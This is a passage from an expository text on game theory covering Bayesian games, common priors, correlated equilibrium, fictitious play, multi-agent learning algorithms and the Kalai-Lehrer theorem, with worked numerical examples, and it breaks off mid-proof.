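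In another equilibrium, each baker expects the other to cut prices whatever the other's costs, so x is 1 and every type should cut. The lottery determines what each baker believes about the other's costs, but not about the other's plan.

Harsanyi's method also requires that the players' beliefs could all have come from one lottery. He called such beliefs consistent, and we can test for consistency using only the bakers' beliefs. Low-cost Ada's odds that Ben's costs are like hers are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and high-cost Ada's are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The product is 6. The odds that Ada's costs are like Ben's are 2 for low-cost Ben and 3 for high-cost Ben, so their product is also 6. The two products always match if the beliefs come from one lottery. If high-cost Ben thought Ada equally likely to have low or high costs, his odds would be 1 and Ben's product would be 2, so no single lottery could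 have produced the bakers' beliefs. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version that still works in that case, which treats low-cost Ada and high-cost Ada as separate players, only one of whom gets to play.

Types can represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs that players might hold. Mertens and Zamir (1985) proved this in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* by building a formal model of the infinite hierarchies. A player's complete hierarchy amounts to a probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' complete hierarchies, so there is no further level to add. Coherence means, for example, that if high-cost Ada gives Ben's low costs a probability of 0.4, her joint beliefs about his costs and his opinions must also give them 0.4. The collection of all such hierarchies is the universal type space. Mertens and Zamir also showed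 that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game with incomplete information. Their proof used topological assumptions, which are roughly assumptions about which possibilities lie close together. Heifetz and Samet (1998) later proved, in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, that a universal space exists without them.

The universal space contains every coherent belief, so it yields no predictions without assumptions about which beliefs the players hold.

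### What rationality alone rules out

Suppose all players know the payoffs and maximise expected utility, all believe this about each other, all believe that all believe it, and so on. Game theorists call this common belief in rationality. Under it, nobody can expect an opponent to choose a strategy that is not a best response to any belief, so the players can rule such strategies out. Some of the remaining strategies may then not be best responses to any belief about what is left, and the players can rule those out too. The strategies that survive every round are the rationalizable ones. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce developed this theory independently in 1984, and Tan and Werlang later derived it from explicit assumptions about what Bayesian players know about each other.

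How much Bayesian rationality rules out depends on the game. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example that amounts to matching pennies for nine points, with a safe option for each player. The table shows the matcher's winnings, which equal the mismatcher's losses.

| | Mismatcher plays safe | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
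|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays safe | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Matcher plays heads | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Matcher plays tails | −2 | −9 | 9 |

If the top row were 10, 11 and 11, the matcher would play safe whatever he expected the mismatcher to do. Knowing this, she would play safe too and lose 10 instead of 11, so two rounds of elimination would settle the game. With Aumann's numbers, no strategy is eliminated. The matcher shows whichever side he is sure she will show, and she shows the opposite of the side she is sure he will show, so each heads or tails strategy is a best response to one of the other player's. The safe options are best responses to each other, so all six strategies are rationalizable. Each player can be rational, believe the other is rational, and still be certain of winning nine points from the other.

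Common belief in rationality therefore rules out nothing here, as in Spohn's game for Charlie and Lucy.

### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann concluded that if the players also have a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because of private information, their play forms a correlated equilibrium, an idea he had introduced in 1974.

A correlated equilibrium is easiest to picture with a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and privately tells each player only his own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow his suggestion when the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's suggestion carries no information about the others'.

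In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Each then gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and the chance of a crash is one in nine.

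Now suppose the mediator chooses each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so he expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No lottery over the Nash equilibria gives both drivers that much, since their payoffs in any of those equilibria add up to at most 9.33. The mediator can raise each driver's expected payoff to 5.25 by choosing "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 1/4. A driver told to swerve then expects the same payoff from swerving as from driving on.

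In Aumann's theorem, a correlated equilibrium arises without a mediator. The theorem starts from a set of possible states of the world, each a complete description that includes what every player knows and does. The players share a prior over these states. Each player knows his own action and has private information that narrows down the possible states. If in every state each player maximises his expected payoff given his information, the prior distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

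The proof starts from the fact that a rational player, whatever his information, takes an action that gives him the highest expected payoff. He therefore cannot gain from a rule such as "whenever I would swerve, drive on instead", because in each situation the rule only swaps his action for one that is no better. This remains true on average over all the situations, weighted by their prior probabilities. A correlated equilibrium is defined by the absence of any profitable rule of this kind, and here the player's own information takes the place of the mediator's suggestion. Aumann also showed the converse, that any correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

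In the nine-point game, a common prior determines what both players do. By playing safe, the matcher can guarantee that he wins at least 1, and the mismatcher can guarantee that she loses at most 1. If they share a prior, his expected gain equals her expected loss, so both must be exactly 1. If there were any chance that she would show a penny, he could expect more than 1 by always playing safe. She therefore always plays safe, and so does he.

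### The player's own choice as part of the state

For Savage, a state is what a person reacts to and cannot affect. Aumann's states also specify each player's own choice, so it looks as if the state forces that choice.

Aumann replied that the model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will choose. Each player is likewise uncertain about the others' choices. A driver who has decided to swerve knows that he will not drive on, but the other driver does not, so he has to consider states in which he drives on to work out what she expects. He is free to choose either action, and if he chose differently, the state would be different.

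It is also puzzling how a player can learn about others from his own choice, as the driver seems to do when he infers from "swerve" that the other driver is equally likely to swerve or not. Aumann answers that he learns from the information that led him to swerve, which his choice only reflects. This is a fair answer if he has such information, but if he simply makes up his mind without any clue about the other driver, the correlation between their choices has no source.

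The approach does give a better account of mixed strategies. In Aumann's interpretation, each player knows which side of the coin he will show, and the probability of one half describes the other player's uncertainty about it. This is easier to believe than that serious people make important decisions by tossing a coin, especially when they gain nothing by it. Harsanyi had made a related point in 1973 by showing that small private differences in payoffs can make players who choose definite actions look as if they are randomising.

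### Where would a shared prior come from?

Aumann described equilibrium as an "unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view, but he also wrote that the common prior is the one element of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. Savage derived a separate probability for each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, players who are rational in every state play a correlated equilibrium in which their priors may differ, and if they also have a common prior, it is an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

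When players have different priors, Bayesian rationality permits many outcomes. In the nine-point game, suppose both players always show a penny. The matcher thinks the pennies will match with probability 2/3, and the mismatcher thinks they will differ with probability 2/3. Each expects to win 3 from the other, more than the 2 they would expect from playing safe, so both are maximising expected utility. Aumann notes that in any two-person game without weakly dominated options (ones that are never better and sometimes worse than some alternative), different priors can let both players expect almost their highest possible payoff at the same time. This is a good reason for a theorist to want common priors, but it does not show that people have them.

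Aumann also had a more principled argument. Tastes are personal, but probabilities are estimates, which can be biased or mistaken and can sensibly be checked with an expert. He saw no rational basis for two people to disagree if they have always had the same information, a view he credited to Harsanyi. He had already shown in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people share a prior, and their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. The two confident players above therefore cannot share a prior if each knows how confident the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. People do seem to disagree openly in this way, for instance about elections and share prices. A defender of common priors has to say that such people are irrational, or that they do not fully know each other's opinions.

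Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions what the prior describes. If the states only represent the players' present beliefs, there was never a time before the players had their private information, so an assumption about their beliefs at that time is meaningless. If there was such a time, the model requires each player to hold probabilities for his own future actions, and Gul considers that reading distinctively non-Bayesian. Harsanyi had admitted a similar awkwardness in his lottery, which implies that a player exists for a moment without knowing his own type, even though a baker like Ada always knows her own costs. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, concludes that Aumann's defence is purely formal, and suggests that common priors make more sense as a description of people who reason alike, which takes them outside Bayesian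 theory. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, also denies that correlated equilibrium is unavoidable for Bayesian players.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answer the worry that there was no earlier time when the players held a common prior by restating the assumption in terms of their present beliefs. The bakers' odds show that this is possible, because the test compared only what each type believes now and would have failed if those beliefs could not have come from a common prior. So the assumption has a meaning, but this does not explain why anyone's beliefs should pass the test.

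Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, gives a reason for two people to share a prior. Each got their prior through some process, perhaps genes and upbringing. If each believes that the process was just as likely to have given them each other's priors, then their priors must be the same. Someone who keeps a different prior has to believe that the process favoured him. Many people do believe that about their own upbringing, so they can still disagree, but about how their priors arose.

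Lipman (2003) found that a common prior restricts any finite number of levels of belief much less than it seems to. At those levels, it requires only that the players' priors agree on which possibilities have positive probability. This is consistent with the bakers' test, which assumes that both bakers know the table of types, know that the other knows it, and so on through every level. Nobody could ask two real players enough questions to cover every level, so the common prior assumption gets much of its force from beliefs that no one can check.

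The common prior is best read as a substantive claim about how similar people's prior beliefs are, and it needs to be justified in each application. Two insurers who study the same accident records may well have nearly the same prior, but two strangers playing a single game have given each other no reason to expect a shared one.

### Knowing what the other expects

A common prior still leads only to correlated equilibrium, which may not be Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players who choose definite actions are in Nash equilibrium if each is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the others will do, because each is then making a best response to the others' actual choices.

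When players are unsure of each other's choices, the prediction depends on whether they know each other's forecasts, as Spohn had found. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-person game, if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's forecast, then the two forecasts form a Nash equilibrium. Tan and Werlang had reached the same conclusion under the stronger assumption that all this was common knowledge.

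Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Suppose the matcher thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the mismatcher will show heads, and the mismatcher knows he thinks this. She also knows that he is rational, so she is certain that he will show heads. He knows that she is certain of this and that she is rational, so he must be certain that she will show tails. This contradicts his 70 per cent forecast of heads. Any forecast other than one half leads to a contradiction in the same way.

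With three or more players, the conditions for Nash equilibrium are stronger: the players must have a common prior, and their forecasts must be common knowledge. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a certain payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their pennies match. Matt thinks each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails, but he also thinks they will match with probability 3/4. The bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. Everyone's rationality and forecasts are common knowledge, and any two players agree in their forecasts of the third, but the players have no common prior. The result is not a Nash equilibrium, because in an equilibrium Rowena and Colin would choose independently and the bet would be worth only 1.5.

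These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach a Nash equilibrium by accident. To count on reaching one, though, a player has to be right about what the others will do or what they expect, and he can't learn this from Savage's axioms or from common belief in rationality. Spohn thought that such knowledge would have to come from experience. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger did not want to make too much of the story, and it works only because the salesman has a record of earlier customers. Two people who play once may have no such record. In a repeated game, each player builds up a record of the other as they play.

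## What is there to learn when the other player learns too?

In a repeated game, the opponent whose choices a player records has also been watching him. Once the matcher acts on his count of the mismatcher's past choices, she can see what he does and change her choices in response.

In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, the economist Peyton Young describes learning about another learner as a feedback loop in which "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". A player acts on what she has learned about the other player and on what she hopes to find out next. He sees her actions, so her attempt to learn his behaviour may change it, and her own behaviour may change in response.

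Each player therefore faces a non-stationary environment, one whose behaviour changes over time. Games against nature can be non-stationary too, as when rainfall drifts over the decades, and a farmer can allow for that by giving recent years more weight. But the farmer's planting does not affect the rain, whereas a player's actions affect what an opponent learns and therefore how she plays.

*Game-theoretic models of learning and their properties* illustrates the difference with slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must decide how long to keep trying new ones. The chapter describes a solution from 1979, in which the gambler computes an index for each machine from its own record and always plays the machine with the highest index. This works because a machine's payouts do not depend on how the gambler plays the others. The matcher could treat heads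 and tails as two machines, but heads would start to pay less once the mismatcher noticed the matcher favouring it.

A player can also use the loop to his advantage. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) gives an example like this one, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
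| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns more from Down than from Up whatever the column player does. But if he always plays Down, a column player who learns from his record will settle on Left, and he will earn 2 a round. He would earn 3 by always playing Up, because she would learn to play Right. He can only find this out by thinking about how she learns.

To learn from experience, a player needs something about his opponent that stays the same while both of them learn. He might look for it in how often she takes each action, in the distribution her private information comes from, or in the complete rule by which she reacts.

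### Counting her moves

In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, a player assumes that his opponent chooses her action each round with the same unknown probabilities. He keeps a weight for each of her actions and adds 1 to it whenever she takes that action. Each action's share of the total weight is his probability that she will take it next, and he plays a best response to those probabilities. The starting weights express his beliefs about her play before the first round.

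The economist John Nachbar explains in *Belief Learning* that this is Bayesian updating with a particular prior. Suppose the matcher thinks that the mismatcher shows heads with the same probability q in every round. His prior over q is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to qᵃ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵇ⁻¹ for some positive numbers a and b. If she shows heads h times in t rounds, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by qʰ(1 − q)ᵗ⁻ʰ. The result is another Beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + t − h in place of b. His probability for heads in the next round is its average:

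(a + h) / (a + b + t)

The starting weights of fictitious play are a and b. The forecast is a weighted average of the observed frequency h/t, with weight t/(t + a + b), and the prior forecast a/(a + b), with the remaining weight. Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior and the forecast (h + 1)/(t + 2), as in the example of the coin that fell heads 7 times in 10.

Both players of matching pennies now learn this way. The matcher starts with weights of 1.5 for heads and 2 for tails, and the mismatcher with 2 for heads and 1.5 for tails. The table gives each player's weights for the other's choices before each round, heads first.

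| Round | Matcher's weights | Matcher shows | Mismatcher's weights | Mismatcher shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | tails | 2, 1.5 | tails | matcher |
| 2 | 1.5, 3 | tails | 2, 2.5 | heads | mismatcher |
| 3 | 2.5, 3 | tails | 2, 3.5 | heads | mismatcher |
| 4 | 3.5, 3 | heads | 2, 4.5 | heads | matcher |
| 5 | 4.5, 3 | heads | 3, 4.5 | heads | matcher |
| 6 | 5.5, 3 | heads | 4, 4.5 | heads | matcher |
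| 7 | 6.5, 3 | heads | 5, 4.5 | tails | mismatcher |
| 8 | 6.5, 4 | heads | 6, 4.5 | tails | mismatcher |
| 9 | 6.5, 5 | heads | 7, 4.5 | tails | mismatcher |
| 10 | 6.5, 6 | heads | 8, 4.5 | tails | mismatcher |

Each player's model of the other is false. Each believes that the other's choices are independent tosses of one coin. In fact neither randomises, and the side each shows in a given round is determined by the other's record. In rounds 7 to 10 the matcher's probability that the mismatcher will show heads is 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.52, so he expects to gain each time, but he loses all four rounds.

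The winning runs last 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds, and each later run is one round longer than the one before. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, each player's forecast is within about one percentage point of one half. The players have learned the equilibrium probabilities almost exactly, yet in the next run they show the same pair of sides 101 times in a row.

### Where the counts lead

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies under fictitious play always approach Nash equilibrium. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists other games where they do, including games where all players have the same interests and, barring coincidences among the payoffs, two-player games where one player has only two actions. With such coincidences, the frequencies can fail to approach equilibrium even when both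 players have two actions, depending on how the players choose between equally good actions.

Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that in zero-sum games the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. This distance is the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved the conjecture in 2014 for players who may break ties in the least helpful way, and *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved it for games without ties. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the distance shrinks only like 1/t^(1/k). They checked the construction in the proof-checking language Lean. When k is 8, each player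 has 76 actions, and halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times at Karlin's rate.

Even when the frequencies approach the set of equilibria, they need not converge to a single one. Suppose the matcher wins 1 if the pennies match and nothing otherwise, and the mismatcher may avoid the contest by paying him 1/4. Any probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4 is then an equilibrium strategy for the matcher. Moon proves that in games like this, if the matcher starts without a record, his frequency of heads never converges to any of these values, however the players break ties.

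Equilibrium frequencies also don't guarantee equilibrium payoffs. Two people walk towards each other every day on a narrow path, and each earns 1 if they take different sides and 0 if they take the same side. Both begin with a weight of 1 on the other going north and 0.5 on the other going south. Each expects the other to go north, so both go south. This raises the weight on south to 1.5, so the next day both go north. They keep switching sides together and block each other every day. Each takes each side half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but earns 0 a day instead of the equilibrium average of 1/2.

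In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that the frequencies themselves can fail to converge. His counterexample resembles rock-paper-scissors, but a win is worth 1 and a loss or a tie is worth 0, so the game is not zero-sum. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose the row player opens with rock and the column player with paper, and each repeats his last action when another is equally good. They play rock against paper for 1 round, scissors against paper for 2, scissors against rock for 4, paper against rock for 7, paper against scissors for 12 and rock against scissors for 19. They then repeat the same six pairs in longer runs.

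While the row player is losing with scissors to rock, his record of the column player's choices still contains more paper than rock, so he keeps playing scissors. By the time rock has overtaken paper in his record, she has seen so much scissors that she will stay with rock for even longer. Eventually, each run is roughly 50 per cent longer than the last. Paper makes up 42 per cent of the row player's choices after round 45 but only 16 per cent after round 118, and such swings never die out. Because somebody wins every round, the players together earn 1 a round, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium.

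Whether the frequencies converge can depend on the starting moves. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) reports that they converge to equilibrium in Shapley's game if both players open with the same action. But Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran one of Shapley's games for many rounds from the original starting moves and observed the growing runs. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) varies a payoff parameter in Shapley's game and finds regular cycles at both ends of its range and chaotic play in between.

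### Learning which types nature draws

A player could instead try to learn something that comes from nature. Ada and Ben, the two bakers with private costs, knew the probabilities with which nature drew those costs. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, study players who have to learn such probabilities. In their model, nature draws new types in every round from one fixed distribution. The players know its general form but not its parameters, and each has his own prior over those parameters. At the end of each round, everybody sees the types and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

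If Ada and Ben publish their costs every evening, Ada's record of costs is like a record of coin tosses. Today's prices do not affect tomorrow's costs, so the feedback loop does not change what she is learning about.

It would still affect the prices, but Tao and Xu exclude that by assumption. In every round the players reach a Bayesian equilibrium of the one-round game, given their current beliefs about the distribution. They are also myopic, meaning each cares only about the current round, so nobody sets a price to influence a rival's later behaviour. Tao and Xu prove that the equilibria then converge to the one the players would reach if they all knew the true distribution, and they calculate how fast.

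The players do not need a common prior, an improvement on Harsanyi's model, but Tao and Xu assume that the players' differing beliefs are common knowledge. They also distinguish Ada's uncertainty about Ben's costs today, which she cannot eliminate by learning, from her uncertainty about the distribution of costs, which shrinks as the record grows. Her own costs today are a small piece of evidence about that distribution. The two versions of the model differ in how they handle this evidence, but their strategies become the same as the data accumulate.

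A baker who has learned the probabilities may still not know what her rival will do. The bakers' game had two equilibria, one in which only low-cost bakers cut prices and one in which everybody does, and Ada could not work out which plan Ben is following, however much data she had on costs. Tao and Xu prove that the equilibrium is unique under certain conditions, roughly that each player's own action matters more than all the rivals' actions together. Where those conditions fail, Ada has to learn about Ben's behaviour.

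### Learning how she reacts

The mismatcher followed the same rule in all ten rounds of matching pennies, showing the opposite of whichever side had the larger weight in her record of the matcher. Her choices varied because that record changed.

If the matcher knew this rule and her starting weights, he could work out her next coin from his own past choices. She begins with weights of 2 on heads and 1.5 on tails, so she will show tails, and he shows tails. Her weights become 2 and 2.5, so she will show heads, and he shows heads. By alternating, he wins every round. Her prior treats the order of his choices as irrelevant, so she sees a player who shows heads half the time and never notices the pattern.

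The opponent's rule for choosing actions is a strategy for the repeated game. It already includes whatever she will learn and how she will respond, so it stays fixed while her actions change. A Bayesian can therefore treat her whole strategy as the unknown state, start with a prior over strategies, and update on what she does.

Let w(s) be his prior probability that she uses strategy s, and let s(a | h) be the probability that s gives to action a after history h. Suppose that by history h she has taken actions a₁, …, aₜ, each after the history h₁, …, hₜ that came before it. The posterior weight of s is

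w(s | h) = w(s) × s(a₁ | h₁) × … × s(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ N

where N is the sum of the same product over all the strategies he considers possible. His own choices do not appear in the formula, because their probabilities do not depend on which strategy she uses and so cancel out. His forecast for her next action is the weighted average

f(a | h) = Σₛ w(s | h) × s(a | h)

Since f gives a probability for every action after every history, f is itself a strategy. If he were certain that she plays f, he would assign the same probability to every course of play as he does under his original prior, whatever he does himself. This follows from a version of a theorem by the mathematician Harold Kuhn. Nachbar calls f the reduced form of the belief.

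For example, suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma considers two strategies equally likely for his opponent. One is to cooperate with probability 1/2 in every round, regardless of past play. The other is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The player's forecast of cooperation in round 1 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. If the opponent does cooperate, the posterior weight of tit-for-tat rises to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The forecast for round 2 depends on the player's own move in round 1. If he cooperated, it is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If he defected, a tit-for-tat opponent will defect, so the forecast is only 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

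A fictitious player would make the same forecast in both cases, because he counts only the opponent's moves. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone, he would always defect. Against tit-for-tat with a discount factor of 0.9, he would earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14, while cooperating throughout would earn 30.

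Kuhn's reduction also works in reverse. Any rule that turns histories into forecasts is a possible strategy for the opponent, so anyone who uses the rule forecasts like a Bayesian who is certain the opponent plays that strategy. Requiring players to be Bayesian therefore doesn't rule out any way of forecasting an opponent, and any restriction must come from the choice of prior.

### The price of a fixed target

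That choice is hard because there are so many strategies. In ten rounds of matching pennies, a player might have to choose after any of 349,525 histories, which gives 2 to the power 349,525 strategies even without randomising. If the game never ends, there are too many for any prior to give each a positive probability. A player can still learn, just as someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias can learn the true bias even though the prior gives each possible bias probability zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian forecasts of play become accurate if the prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually played.

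There is also less evidence to learn from than with a coin, where every toss is evidence about the same probability. A history never recurs, because every later history is longer. In ten rounds, the matcher sees how the mismatcher responds to only 10 of the 349,525 possible histories, once each. He can learn about her response to one history from her response to another only if his prior connects them. Tit-for-tat is easy to learn because its move depends only on what the other player did in the last round.

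If the mismatcher is a Bayesian, her strategy depends on her prior over the matcher's strategies, and his depends on his prior over hers. For his prior to include her actual strategy, it must also account for how she learns about him. Two players using fictitious play don't meet this requirement. Each assumes the other plays with the same probabilities every round, regardless of past play, but the best response to that belief does depend on past play. Each player's prior therefore excludes the other's actual strategy. Nachbar has shown that a similar conflict arises for a wide range of priors.

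### Machines that learn against machines

Computer scientists who design programs to learn alongside other learners face the same choice. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) sets two minimal requirements for such a program. It should learn to play optimally against stationary opponents, who choose with the same probabilities whatever has happened, and converge to a Nash equilibrium when all players use the same program. The closest earlier program, WoLF-IGA, met both requirements only in games with two players and two actions each, and it needed to observe the opponent's probabilities as well as actions.

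AWESOME stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". Each copy computes the same equilibrium in advance and starts by playing it. After each block of rounds, it compares every player's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities. If they differ too much, it tests whether the frequencies match those of the previous block. It moves towards a best response as long as they match, and otherwise discards everything and starts again. The blocks grow longer and the tests stricter, so that chance fluctuations need not cause restarts for ever. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the program meets both requirements for any finite number of players and actions.

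The program detects that an opponent's strategy is changing but does not try to learn how it changes, and Powers and colleagues objected to this. A program that considers only stationary opponents must always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and against tit-for-tat it earns 1 a round when it could earn 3. The two requirements also guarantee nothing if even one opponent is neither stationary nor a copy of the same program.

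They raised a similar objection to another standard, no regret. A program has no regret if, in the long run, it earns at least as much as any single action would have earned against the opponents' actual moves. Suppose a program cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and earns 300. Against the same 100 cooperative moves, defection would have earned 500, so the program appears to have lost 200. But tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

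Powers and colleagues proposed that a designer should choose a class of opponents, such as those who remember only a known number of rounds. The program should do nearly as well as possible against that class and protect itself in case the opponent falls outside it. In Bayesian terms, the designer restricts the prior to certain reaction rules and adds protection in case that prior is wrong.

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sorted programs by how they deal with non-stationarity. The simplest ignore it and treat the other players as part of a fixed environment. Some programs forget old data, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, or learn models of the opponents they meet. The most sophisticated use what the survey calls theory of mind, allowing for opponents who are modelling them in return. Fictitious play belongs with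 the simplest, since it gives the first round as much weight as the latest.

Newer versions of fictitious play partly anticipate the opponent's reaction. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes one from 2023 in which each player responds to both the opponent's past moves and the move the opponent would make next under fictitious play. Other recent research studies the paths that players' strategies follow when they keep changing. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats cycles like Shapley's as a normal outcome of learning and looks for ways to identify the stable ones, which researchers still do not understand well in games with many players.

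## When do Bayesian players learn to predict each other?

A player who tries to learn his opponent's whole strategy cannot give every possible strategy a positive probability, which raises the question of how much of the truth his prior must contain for him to learn to predict his opponent. Most later work on the subject either extends or disputes the answer Kalai and Lehrer (1993) gave in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*.

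Players learn to forecast play accurately if nobody's beliefs exclude anything that can actually happen. If every player also best-responds to his beliefs, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players do not need to have a common prior, know each other's payoffs, or believe that anyone else is rational.

### What the theorem assumes

Two or more players repeat a stage game forever. Each player has finitely many actions, discounts future payoffs, and knows their own payoff for every combination of actions. After each round, every player sees what all the others did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring.

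Each player starts with a belief about each opponent's strategy. By Kuhn's reduction, he can summarise that belief as one strategy. If he has several opponents, he must also believe that they choose independently of each other after any history. Matt violates this condition because he thought Rowena's and Colin's pennies were more likely to match than independent choices would allow. Each player then plays an exact best response to his beliefs, considering all future rounds as well as the current one.

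The last assumption is absolute continuity. Let Q be the probability distribution over infinite courses of play that the players' actual strategies generate. Let P be the distribution that one player expects, given his knowledge of his own strategy and his beliefs about the others. Absolute continuity means that, for each player's P, every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The condition is demanding because an event may concern infinitely many rounds, such as "she shows heads in every round". Someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives positive probability to every finite run of heads, but probability zero to heads for ever.

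*Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) restates the theorem's two conclusions. For any small ε > 0, with probability one there is a round after which each player's probability for every future event is within ε of the true one. From some round on, the distribution of future play is also within ε of the distribution that some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would generate. Levy stresses that players may rotate among several such equilibria rather than settle on one.

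### Cooperating until provoked

Two players play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each round, a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The discount factor is 0.9. One strategy is to cooperate until provoked, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. Other strategies follow the same rule but also start defecting unprovoked after t rounds, where t is 0, 1, 2 and so on.

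A player thinks with probability 1/2 that his opponent will cooperate until provoked, and with probability (1/3)ᵗ⁺¹ that she will defect unprovoked after t rounds. The probabilities 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on add up to the other half. Each cooperative round eliminates one of the planned defections. After n such rounds, those that remain have a total prior weight of 1/2 × 3⁻ⁿ, so the posterior probability that she will cooperate until provoked is

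(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 3⁻ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 3⁻ⁿ)

| Cooperative rounds so far | Probability that she will cooperate until provoked | Forecast of cooperation in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.992 |

He expects a discounted total of 20 if he cooperates until she defects, and about 12.7 if he defects at once. Every cooperative round makes further cooperation look better, so he never defects first. If she has the same prior and patience, they cooperate forever and each becomes nearly certain of what the other will do. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game.

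Suppose only the prior changes, and each player now thinks the other will defect from the first round with probability 0.95 and cooperate until provoked with probability 0.05. Defecting at once is then worth 10.2 and cooperating until provoked 10.05, so both defect. Each sees the other defect, becomes certain that she will always do so, and is right. Absolute continuity still holds and the players again reach an equilibrium, but they earn 1 a round instead of 3. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore does not predict which equilibrium players will reach. That depends on their priors, and two players with pessimistic priors never collect the evidence that would have changed their minds.

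### Why the forecasts merge

The first step of the proof is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, about two people who watch the same data with different probabilities in mind. In a game, one of the two is the player, with his distribution P. The other is an imaginary observer who knows everyone's actual strategy and so has the distribution Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, goes through the proof using the likelihood ratio

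Z(h) = Q(h) / P(h)

which measures how much more probable the history h was under the truth than under the player's beliefs. The ratio starts at 1. It rises when something happens that the player thought less likely than it really was, and falls in the opposite case.

From the player's point of view, the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. If he averages its value after the next round, using his own probabilities for the next combination of actions a, he gets its present value:

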